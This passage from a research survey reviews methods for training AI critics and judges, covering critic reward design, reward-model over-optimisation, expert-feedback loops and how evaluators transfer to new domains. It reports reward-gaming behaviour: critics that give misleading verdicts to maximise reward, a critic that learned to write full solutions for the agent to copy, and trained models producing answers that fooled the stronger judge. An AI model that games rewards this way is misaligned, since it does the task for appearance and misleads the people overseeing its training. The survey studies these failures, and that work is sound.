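*Critique-RL* (October 2025) tested this kind of reward in early experiments on school mathematics problems. At first, the critic earned 1 point whenever the revised answer was right. It became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. The researchers then cut the reward to 0.2 when the original answer had already been right. The critic corrected more mistakes, but it also led the solver to abandon more right answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

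A simple model shows why. Suppose the critic's estimate of the chance that an answer is right is $p$. If it approves, the solver keeps the answer. If it objects, a right answer survives with probability $s$, and the solver fixes a wrong one with probability $f$. Let a fixed answer earn $w_{\text{fix}}$ and a preserved one $w_{\text{keep}}$. Objecting then earns more on average when

$$(1-p)\,f\,w_{\text{fix}} > p\,(1-s)\,w_{\text{keep}}.$$

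If $f = 0.1$, $s = 0.8$ and both outcomes earn 1 point, the critic should object only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the answer is wrong, so it will approve many answers that are probably wrong. If preserving a right answer earns only 0.2 points instead, the critic should object unless it is at least 71% sure that the answer is right. Each policy maximizes its reward, but both produce misleading verdicts. *Critique-RL* also tried subtracting the original answer's score from the revision's. That doesn't change which critique of a given answer earns the most, and the critic was again too cautious.

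*ReCrit* (2026) deals with this by scoring four cases separately. It gives the largest reward for fixing a wrong answer, a smaller reward for preserving a right one, a small penalty for leaving a wrong one wrong, and the largest penalty for spoiling a right one. This gives researchers more control over how cautious the critic is. In the simple model above, though, the four scores only change the point at which objecting becomes worthwhile, and don't reward an accurate verdict for its own sake.

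*Critique-RL* trains its critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key, and no answers are revised. In the second, it earns a point if the revision is correct and a smaller amount if its verdict is correct, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, combines both kinds of reward in a single stage and treats feedback that brings no improvement as neutral.

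With 7-billion-parameter models, the solver alone got 45.7% of MATH problems right, compared with 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by *Critique-RL*'s. The critic's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time with CTRL and 85.2% with *Critique-RL*. The CTRL figures come from *Critique-RL*, which adapted CTRL's method from code to mathematics.

In tests on a smaller model, better judgment did not by itself produce better advice. After the first stage alone, the critic's verdicts on MATH were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL, but the solver's revised answers were no more accurate with its advice than with CTRL's (45.9% against 46.1%). With a critic that skipped the first stage but kept the verdict reward in the second, verdicts were right 79.7% of the time and revised answers 47.6%, not far below the full method's 82.8% and 48.6%. So most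 of the benefit seems to come from rewarding verdicts, and less from training in two stages.

### Verdicts on unfamiliar problems

The critics trained on three collections of mathematics problems. The researchers also tested them on TheoremQA, which has harder questions from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4% with *Critique-RL* and to 21.1% with CTRL, so the two methods were nearly tied.

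The results with a different solver, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, are more informative about judgment. The table also includes two hypothetical critics, one that approves every answer and one that rejects every answer. Their scores follow from the solver's accuracy, which was 84.6% on MATH-500 and 21.6% on TheoremQA.

| Critic | MATH-500, revised answers | MATH-500, verdicts | TheoremQA, revised answers | TheoremQA, verdicts |
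|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | – | 84.6% | – | 21.6% |
| Rejects everything | – | 15.4% | – | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 85.6% | 83.4% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| CTRL | 85.8% | 84.8% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| *Critique-RL* | 86.6% | 93.0% | 30.4% | 51.1% |

On both tests, CTRL's verdicts were about as accurate as approving every answer. *Critique-RL*'s 51.1% accuracy on TheoremQA was more than double the other critics', as the paper emphasises, but far below what a critic would get by rejecting every answer. *Critique-RL* had learned to judge familiar mathematics well but approved far too many wrong answers elsewhere. The pattern was the same with a 72-billion-parameter solver (46.6% for *Critique-RL* and 21.1% for CTRL).

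Even so, the reasoning model's answers on TheoremQA improved by 7 to 9 points with every critic. Advice from a critic that approves nearly everything can't contain many corrections. The experiment didn't test the solver trying again without a critique, and a second attempt alone may account for much of the gain. An improved revision is therefore weak evidence that the critic understood what was wrong.

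### Advising an agent partway through a task

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) dropped both the verdict reward and the initial fine-tuning on critiques. Its method, Caddie, stops an agent at a random step of a task. The critic writes 16 different pieces of advice about that situation, and the agent continues separately with each one until it finishes. Each piece of advice earns 1 point if it leads to success and 0 otherwise, and these rewards train only the critic. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice.

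The main task was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. In one version the agent searched 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searched Wikipedia. A 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of an equally small agent from 21.6% to 46.9% with supplied passages, and from 10.4% to 21.1% with Wikipedia. With supplied passages, training the agent directly worked slightly better than adding the critic, reaching 49.7%. But a new critic trained to advise that improved agent raised its score to 63.6%, even though further training of the agent alone had stopped helping.

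The researchers then gave the original critics' advice to three agents that had played no part in training.

| Agent | Supplied passages: alone | With critic | Gain | Wikipedia: alone | With critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 41.63% | 13.19 | 19.94% | 20.75% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 55.94% | 9.31 | 26.69% | 27.50% | 0.81 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 51.00% | 12.44 | 20.06% | 26.25% | 6.19 |

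With supplied passages, the gains are large, and the agents that improved are much bigger than the critic. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3's gain is distinguishable from noise. A stronger model did not necessarily give good advice. When Kimi K3 acted as its own critic without special training, its success rate with supplied passages fell to 30.2%.

The critics also helped on most of the new tasks, which involved customer service and harder web searches. The exception was the critic trained with supplied passages, which lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success at web search from 48.8% to 44.5%. On those searches, the smaller agent gained most from suggestions about what to look for, while the larger one gained most from advice to stop searching and answer. In two of the paper's examples, the critic gave the exact title that the question asked for, but the agent had already found it, so the useful part was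 the advice to stop.

Handing over the answer becomes a serious problem when the critic can work it out alone. In experiments on mathematics, after a few hundred training steps, the critic began writing complete solutions for the agent to copy. The reward encourages this because a correct solution that the agent always copies earns the maximum, while ordinary advice leaves some chance of failure. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks where the agent still has to gather information. They didn't test whether the critic's diagnoses were true, so Caddie's results are evidence that its advice is useful, but not that its judgment is good.

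### When a model decides whether the work improved

Creative writing has no answer key, so *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026) uses a large model, gpt-oss-120B, to judge whether a revision is better. The study is motivated by the observation that good criticism can be useless to a particular writer. A large critic asked the writer to rework a martial-arts story, from its symbolism to its ending, while a smaller critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a rival. The judge rated the large critic's comments higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the writer, an 8-billion-parameter model, followed the smaller critic's comments far better (8.75 against 3.50).

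The reward, called TAIScore, is meant to favour advice that this writer can use. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the writer revises the draft once for each. The judge reads the request, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect of the work improved, and whether everything still fits the request. Then it gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

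The writer also trains, using preference pairs in which the revision beat its draft. The same judge selects these pairs in another comparison, this time without seeing the critique. In the full method, the critic and writer take turns training for three rounds so that the advice keeps up with the writer's changing weaknesses.

| How the writer's training pairs were made | WritingBench score | Key points covered in research reports |
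|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 | 71.93% |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B as critic | 75.41 | 73.46% |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions only | 75.63 | 74.37% |
| Critic rewarded for good critiques only | 75.18 | 74.19% |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 | 75.21% |
| TAIScore, critic and writer trained in turns | 76.72 | 76.14% |

TAIScore was the best of the three rewards on both tests, but it beat the simpler reward for better revisions by only 0.33 points on WritingBench. The paper's error margins come from generating the outputs three times with one trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

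WritingBench provides better evidence that the content of the critiques matters. Before the writer was trained, revising with a critique of the same draft raised scores by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 with no critique and 0.55 with a critique of a different draft. About a third of the improvement therefore came from having a second try. The TheoremQA results lack this no-critique comparison.

But every reward in this experiment depends on gpt-oss-120B's judgment. It applies its own taste when deciding whether a critique found a "real weakness", so a critic that learns to satisfy it learns that taste. The small critic could still give better advice than gpt-oss-120B, because it was trained to turn the judge's standards into advice the writer could act on, but it could not learn a standard that the judge lacks.

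The researchers compared the judge with Claude Opus 4.8 on 800 revisions. The two models shared a top choice for 89.5% of the requests, counting ties, and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. This shows that the scores aren't peculiar to one model, but the comparison didn't test whether either model agrees with good editors. The revisions also came from an untrained critic, so we don't know whether the two judges would still agree after the critic had trained on thousands of examples to raise one judge's scores.

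Three university students provided the only human judgments. On 50 requests, they preferred the TAIScore writer to the original by 42 to 3, and the writer from the full method to the TAIScore writer by 36 to 5. Such large margins make it unlikely that the critic had merely learned to exploit the judge. But the students never compared TAIScore with the simpler reward for better revisions, so the evidence for the more elaborate reward comes only from model judges.

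*Critique-RL* ran a similar experiment on news summaries, with a reward model in place of the answer key. The average difference between the critic's ratings and the reward model's fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. No person rated the summaries, so it is unclear whether the critic learned to recognise good summaries or only to predict the reward model's ratings.

### How far outcomes can replace experts

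When a program can check what matters, outcomes can replace most expert critiques. Training on outcomes is also a better way to teach a critic what a particular solver can use, since an expert writing comments in advance can't know which ones the solver will manage to follow. This approach takes less of people's time but more computing. Caddie needs 16 complete attempts for every situation it trains on, and some tasks, such as those that change files or contact outside services, are hard to restart from the same point that many times.

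Even then, the check has to cover the faults an expert would care about. Training a critic on the median function's tests doesn't reward it for mentioning that the function reorders the caller's list, and the critic might learn to omit this if the extra comment made the solver less likely to pass. Researchers could add a test for this fault once an expert points it out. They could also use later outcomes, such as whether developers keep the code, but those arrive slowly and have many causes. Neither option helps much with a confusing name or a needlessly complicated design, which cause trouble for someone reading the code a year later.

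In design and fiction, someone has to judge by taste whether a revision is better. Experts could do this, and might find comparing two drafts quicker than explaining what is wrong with one, but their preference labels would leave it unclear why one draft won. A sensible compromise would be to train the critic's verdicts with expert critiques, which would fill the role of the answer key in *Critique-RL*, and use revisions to teach it how to phrase its advice. None of these experiments tried that or compared a critic trained on outcomes with one trained on experts' critiques of the same work.

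## Training against a judge built from expert feedback

Experts' reasons and successful revisions can both produce a better judge, but judges are usually used to train another model, and it is harder for a judge to do that well than to score well on a fixed test. The model in training keeps shifting its work towards whatever the judge scores highly, including work the judge overrates. A judge that slightly overrates sad endings may still rank ordinary stories well, but after several hundred steps of training against it, every story might end sadly.

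### Over-optimisation in numbers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large reward model standing in for human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised against a small model while tracking the large one's scores. In the simplest version, a language model writes $n$ answers and the small judge picks its favourite. The true quality of the pick closely followed the formula

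$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. A good judge has a large $\alpha$ and a small $\beta$. The table shows what happens with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, if the judge's scores follow a bell curve. Both scores are in standard deviations above the model's average story.

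| Stories to choose from | Judge's score for its pick | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.40 |

The pick from 10,000 stories gets by far the highest score, but it is a worse story than the pick from 10. As the number of stories grows, the winner's score depends more on the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that purely random errors that follow a bell curve would slow the improvement without reversing it, so the decline must have another cause, such as a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary work but not in extreme cases. With reinforcement learning, quality also rises and then falls, though the formula is slightly different. In their experiments, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point worked no better than stopping early.

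Collecting more labels helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the paper's experiments fit this well. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would then increase the achievable improvement by only about 12%. The theory assumes that the labels record only which answer is better, and that someone chooses the pairs in advance without information about their quality. Neither assumption holds when an expert writes critiques of the model's latest work.

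### A loop of training and fresh feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this approach for cases where experts can judge work well but have time to review only a small part of a model's output. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each plan had to describe the best first experiment for a real research proposal, in enough detail for someone to carry it out in about a week.

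Stronger models played the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a long critique of each piece and then gave it a score out of 100. The researchers supplied some of the taste themselves, since their instructions told Opus 4.1 to dislike clichés and explicit philosophising. The judge started as a copy of the model it was going to train, and the training went round a loop:

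1. Train the model against the judge with reinforcement learning.
2. Stop when over-optimisation begins, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert critique and score a fresh batch of the model's current work.
4. Update the judge with this feedback and resume training.

To measure success, Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then calculated how much of that gap each cheaper method recovered:

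$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{start}}}.$$

Here each $R$ is the expert's average score for the model's outputs: before training ($R_{\text{start}}$), after training with the cheaper method ($R_{\text{method}}$), or after training on the expert's own scores ($R_{\text{expert}}$). On stories, recovering 80% of the gap means raising the average score by about 31 points. The size of the gap depends partly on when the researchers chose to stop training on the expert's scores, which they did by hand as the model's outputs became too similar.

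| Judge | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Rubric in the prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on feedback, lighter versions | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
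| Fine-tuned on feedback, heaviest version | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

The sample counts are given relative to direct training on the expert's scores. The rubric run on stories used about 3,000 samples, which implies about 150,000 for direct training, 50,000 for the heaviest fine-tuning and 7,500 for the lightest.

### Rubrics and fine-tuning

To write a rubric, the expert model read ten pieces of work along with its own assessments and the weaker judge's, and turned the differences into grading instructions. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and used the three that best matched the expert's assessments of new work. They used most of the expert samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation rather than to write the rubrics.

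On stories, the rubrics recovered far more of the gap than the untrained judge did, but almost all of the improvement came in the first round. On plans, the rubrics did no better than the untrained judge. Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B and comes from the same company as its expert, so it may already have applied much of what was in the rubric. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt usually did even worse. Ye and Benton also tried asking for feedback on the pieces where the judge was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing pieces at random.

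Fine-tuning worked much better. In the main version, the judge learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. A small amount of this training made the Qwen3-8B judge agree less with the expert than before, so even the lightest version began with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 in each round. This is practical when the expert is a model, but a human editor who spent ten minutes on each story would need 1,250 hours to write 7,500 critiques.

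The freshness of the feedback mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers restarted Qwen3-8B's training from the beginning with judges saved from different rounds, the judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the judge from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training, and the difference appeared several hundred steps later, when the stories had changed.

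However, fresh labels don't fully remove over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated preference labels. The judges became more reliable, especially when they learned from every round's labels, not just the latest, but the gains faded after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Models that had over-optimised early often failed to recover, even with a better judge. Ye and Benton found the same difficulty, which is why they used so many expert samples to decide when to stop.

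### Scores without feedback, and feedback without scores

Two further experiments on the stories help show which part of the expert's assessment the judge needed. In one, Ye and Benton trained the judge to predict only the expert's score, without the critiques. It received as much data as the heaviest version of fine-tuning. In every round, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps, whereas the judge trained on full assessments could go 800 steps between updates. Each update restored the score-only judge's agreement with the expert, but that agreement collapsed again as the stories changed.

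A simple approximation explains why agreement on current work matters. Reinforcement learning makes a story more likely in proportion to its advantage $A_{\text{judge}}$, which is the judge's score minus its average score for stories on the same topic. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

$$\Delta R_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\big],$$

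where the average is over stories that the model writes now. Training helps if the judge and expert tend to prefer the same ones. In practice the approximation was too optimistic, and sometimes predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Sudden faults such as incoherence or runaway length may be one reason.

The other experiment used the expert's critiques without the scores. The judge was given the critique of a story as a hint and wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the hint, then trained the judge to write the rest without it. In a second version, the hint also included the expert's deliberation and score. Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training the judge to copy the expert's full assessments with a similar amount of data. The score apparently added nothing once the judge had the critique. This is encouraging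 for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67. But a detailed critique also indicates roughly what the score will be, so the judge still had some of that information.

The score-only result is more seriously ambiguous. That judge learned from less information, but it also gave its score immediately, while the other judges wrote out their reasoning first. Either difference could explain its failure.

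Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, provide evidence on this from a broad mixture of requests. They trained judges of several sizes to match a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B. Judges that learned only its scores led to over-optimisation at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and giving the largest one rubrics written by the stronger judge didn't prevent it. Models trained against judges that had first learned to reproduce the stronger judge's written reasoning kept scoring well with the stronger judge. Judges that wrote their own reasoning but had been rewarded only for matching the scores also led to over-optimisation. So the judge needed to learn from the stronger judge's reasoning as well as reason before its verdict.

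Agreement on a fixed test did not predict which judges succeeded. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the stronger judge, the successful 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9, and its counterpart trained without the stronger judge's reasoning scored 85.1. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics scored 89.7 and still failed. However, part of the successful judges' advantage came from answers that fooled the stronger judge, so the stronger judge's high scores don't show that the answers were good.

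Ye and Benton also measured success with the same model that supplied the feedback. No human expert took part, so the results show that a small judge can learn Opus's standards, but not that good editors or researchers would like the work. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and tried the score-only judge only with Qwen3-8B. A collapse in every round is unlikely to be chance, but feedback alone and feedback with scores could differ modestly even though they tied in these few runs. They also didn't train either model on stories or plans written by Opus, so the study doesn't compare critiques with demonstrations.

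### How many labels a critique is worth

The sample savings in the table come mostly from using a cheap judge in place of the expert. They don't measure how many scores or preference pairs one critique can replace. Probably the best-known attempt to estimate that is an older paper, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), which found that one critique was worth about 40 preference pairs.

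In one study, researchers had language models write a critique of each answer in a preference pair, then trained scalar reward models that read the critiques along with the answers. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate on a standard test than one trained on 40 times as many pairs (200,000) without critiques. Critiques by weaker models helped less. With critiques by Command R+, 5,000 pairs did as well as about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18, and with two other models the ratio was about 12.

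The figure of 40 is for a pair with two critiques, one per answer, so a single critique was worth about 20 pairs. More importantly, the reward model was also given GPT-4 Turbo's critiques of the test answers, so much of the improvement may have come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of those answers rather than from anything the reward model had learned. The benefit of Command R+'s critiques largely disappeared at 200,000 pairs, and critiques helped little or did harm when the reward model started from a model that had already learned from many preferences. Ye and colleagues did not train a language model against any of these judges, so the ratio is not evidence about over-optimisation. In an early trial, though, a small set of human critiques gave slightly better accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's.

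Another 2024 estimate is much lower. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) reports matching standard reinforcement learning on summarisation with 20% of the samples, a ratio of 5. The ratio depends on the task, the critic and what the critiques replace.

Newer studies mostly examine how many pairs need a critique. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. They used the critiques to train a model to list the points a good assessment of each pair should cover, then had it produce lists for the other 48,000. If a judge got every attempt at a pair wrong, it could see which points it had missed or misstated, but not the right verdict, and try again. These judges did better on seven tests than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts. They also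 beat RM-NLHF, the earlier method that reduces the human critiques to a bonus. Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, report that predicting the bonus for pairs without critiques worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found something similar with simulated robots. Written reasons for a quarter of the preference pairs kept the benefit of having reasons for all of them. Adding more plain labels soon stopped helping, because they reinforced the judge's reliance on features that happened to accompany good behaviour. Where a judge has this problem, no number of plain labels can replace a critique, so it makes little sense to treat a critique as worth a fixed number of them.

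In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model's critiques to train the writer directly, alongside the usual rewards. One method trained the writer to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise produce only after feedback, and the other trained it to predict the critique. Both beat training on rewards alone in puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. Simply rewarding good revisions improved the revisions but barely changed the first attempts.

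Whether critiques save money also depends on how much each one costs. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compares the cost of labels and explanations in image recognition, where an explanation is a highlighted region rather than text. Explanations cut the number of images needed by a factor of 3 to 10. A label cost 1.2 cents and an explanation about 3.6, so an image with both cost 4.8 cents and had to replace at least four labelled images to break even. In Apple's design experiment, a set of written comments took about seven times as long as a ranking. Comments would therefore be well worth collecting if each set replaced 40 rankings, but not if it replaced only 5.

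## Whether trained judges carry over to new domains

The value of a critique also depends on how widely a judge can apply what it learns from it. If a judge trained on designers' comments could also assess reports and short stories, one collection of critiques would serve many purposes. If it couldn't, experts in every field would have to start again. Researchers call this transfer, meaning performance on kinds of work for which the judge received no critiques in training, but they use the word for several different things:

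- **New subject matter.** A judge that learned from news translations scores medical ones.
- **New kinds of work.** A judge that learned from code reviews assesses essays.
- **New makers.** A judge that learned from one model's work assesses the work of a stronger or different model.
- **From judging to making.** A model that has learned to assess stories, or another model trained against it, writes better ones.

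A critic's ability to judge answers and its ability to help improve them don't necessarily carry over to a new domain together. On the unfamiliar problems of TheoremQA, the critic from *Critique-RL* gave worse verdicts than if it had rejected every answer, yet answers still improved after its advice.

### Translation evaluators on medical text

Translation is a good way to test evaluators on new subject matter because the topic can change while the task and marking scheme stay the same. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, had linguists with medical experience mark errors in translations of biomedical abstracts, collecting about 25,000 judgments across 11 translation directions. They then tested evaluators trained on data from the WMT contests, which use news, conversation and other general texts.

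Comparing results on the medical and WMT sets directly would be misleading, because one set may be harder to rank. In the medical set, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT set. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each evaluator's lead over simple methods such as chrF, which have no training that could favour one subject. Evaluators trained on human ratings had a much smaller lead on medical text, and sometimes none. BERTScore, which uses a language model but was not trained on translation ratings, showed no such drop.

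A lack of medical ratings seems to have been the main limit on COMET, a widely used trained evaluator. Extra training of the underlying language model on medical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Training COMET on 1,000 medical judgments raised its correlation with the experts from 0.287 to 0.313, and training it on 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first thousand brought nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

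Despite this failure, COMET was still the best evaluator on medical text in absolute terms. Retraining it with different amounts of WMT data showed that much of what it learned carried over. With no human ratings, its correlation with experts was 0.12 on general text and 0.07 on medical text. After one pass through each of the two kinds of WMT ratings, it was 0.33 and 0.28. COMET learns only from scores, so the study can't show whether an evaluator that learned from the marked errors would have carried over better.

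### Memes, slang and Classical Chinese

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) shows some of the errors that trained evaluators miss. Every evaluator preferred a reasonable translation to a scrambled or unrelated one, and nearly all tolerated harmless variations such as differently formatted names. But they had blind spots for wrong tenses, substituted titles, and words given their modern meaning instead of their ancient one. A reader who knows only modern Chinese might well make that last mistake too.

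*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that on social media posts, evaluators scored more severe translation errors higher than milder ones, by 31% for xCOMET, 9% for BERTScore and 7% for CometKiwi. In 29% of the samples, xCOMET gave a high score and human annotators gave a low one. The paper attributes this to the evaluators rewarding closeness to the source, since the worst translations of slang and cultural references are often the most literal. BERTScore wasn't trained on human ratings, so training on them can't be the only cause. But xCOMET was trained on errors marked by professionals and still had the problem.

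*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) describes the same preference in translations of Russian memes. Three neural evaluators tended to rank translations made without help among the best and those made with an explanation of the joke among the worst. The human evaluator ranked them in the opposite order.

Informal language seems particularly difficult. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested translations written with instructions about their audience and purpose. These instructions raised a language-model judge's scores but lowered xCOMET's. The judge and the COMET evaluator disagreed on 21–50% of conversations and social media texts, compared with about 10% of more formal writing. Disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong, but the researchers noticed that good informal translations got lower COMET scores.

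### Rubrics for work that nobody has critiqued

EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues from the last section, is meant to extend human critiques to work that has none. Its 12,000 pairs with critiques all come from HelpSteer3, and the 48,000 with only verdicts come from other datasets.

During training, two helper models supervise the judge. The first, a rubric generator, lists up to five points that a good assessment should mention, a skill it learns from lists that Qwen3.7-Max made from the human critiques. The second, a verifier, labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on whether the judge covers it fully, leaves out some or all of it, or contradicts it. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the judge's score for its reasons is

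$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

An assessment with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect has a Keypoint-F1 of $6/9$, or about 0.67. Omitting the incorrect point would have raised it to $6/8 = 0.75$, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, here 1.33, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

Criticisms outside the rubric don't affect this score, so EnGRICH, unlike RM-NLHF, doesn't penalise a sound criticism that the annotators left out. It also doesn't penalise an invented fault outside the rubric. The judge doesn't seem to have exploited this by writing more, since its assessments were about as long as those of judges trained in other ways.

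The rubric generator is trained alongside the judge. On pairs with a human critique, its reward is higher when its rubric ranks the judge's assessments in the same order as the rubric made from the critique does. On pairs without one, its reward is higher when its rubric scores assessments that reached the right verdict above those that reached the wrong one.

Li and colleagues trained two models with EnGRICH and several alternatives. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests and the individual results for the two about writing. LitBench compares stories from Reddit, and the LM Arena pairs come from Chakrabarty and colleagues' collection.

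| Training | Qwen3-4B: average | LitBench | LM Arena | Gemma3-12B: average | LitBench | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 62.76 | 55.49 | 63.10 | 67.04 | 59.62 |
| Imitating the 12,000 critiques | 61.41 | 60.50 | 56.56 | 65.20 | 63.75 | 61.46 |
| Outcome reward | 65.93 | 63.33 | 56.10 | 67.44 | 66.67 | 61.92 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.86 | 63.45 | 56.46 | 66.60 | 65.81 | 61.61 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 63.79 | 57.02 | 67.21 | 67.20 | 61.51 |
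| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 65.69 | 61.15 | 70.32 | 69.58 | 65.24 |

Training models simply to imitate human critiques was a poor way to teach general judgment. It lowered the smaller model's average and made both models worse at comparing stories, though slightly better on the LM Arena pairs. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell most on RewardBench 2, from 52.3% to 46.2%. That benchmark covers factual accuracy, safety and precise instructions, among other things.

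RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, the two earlier methods that reward a judge for giving human reasons, did about as well as outcome reward alone. RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only a fifth of the data, which makes its result more impressive. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs and gained 0.3 points on one model but lost 0.2 on the other, a weaker result than its developers had found. Neither result is conclusive, because the team that reran these methods has a competing one and updated only a small set of added parameters.

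EnGRICH beat outcome reward by about 3 points on both models. All the human critiques came from HelpSteer3, but EnGRICH's lead on that test was only 1.9 points, smaller than on five of the other six tests for Qwen and all six for Gemma. If the judge had only learned the habits of HelpSteer3's annotators, its lead would probably have been larger on HelpSteer3 than on the other tests.

### How much EnGRICH transfers

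The judge had nevertheless trained on most of these kinds of work. The verdict-only data included 8,000 pairs on mathematics and 6,000 each on code, safety and writing, and the writing pairs came from LitBench's training set. HelpSteer3 also has critiques of code and science answers. EnGRICH therefore tests whether critiques of some work improve training on verdicts about other work. Such an improvement could be very useful, because verdicts are much cheaper than critiques, but EnGRICH doesn't test the judge on a domain it has never seen. That would require removing all the writing pairs from training and then testing the judge on writing.

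In another experiment, they froze the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques, so that it couldn't adapt to the new data. The seven scores averaged 66.2 for Qwen and 66.7 for Gemma, about the same as with outcome reward alone (65.9 and 67.4). Rubrics learned from HelpSteer3 were apparently of little use in new domains until the generator had also trained on verdicts from those domains.

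Judges improved as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000, with the verdicts held fixed. But a rubric generator that learns from verdicts might drift from the reasons people had towards whatever predicts their choices. The researchers compared the judge's reasons with human ones only on HelpSteer3, where drift is least likely. Another method used only verdicts, training the judge to favour its own correct assessments over its incorrect ones. On LitBench, it nearly matched EnGRICH for Gemma (69.33 against 69.58).

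### Leaving out a whole domain

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judges on new kinds of work, although that wasn't its main purpose. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with outcome rewards and no human critiques, adding one domain at a time. The table shows the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges. The safety questions in RewardBench are mostly about when a model should refuse a request.

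| Domains in training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
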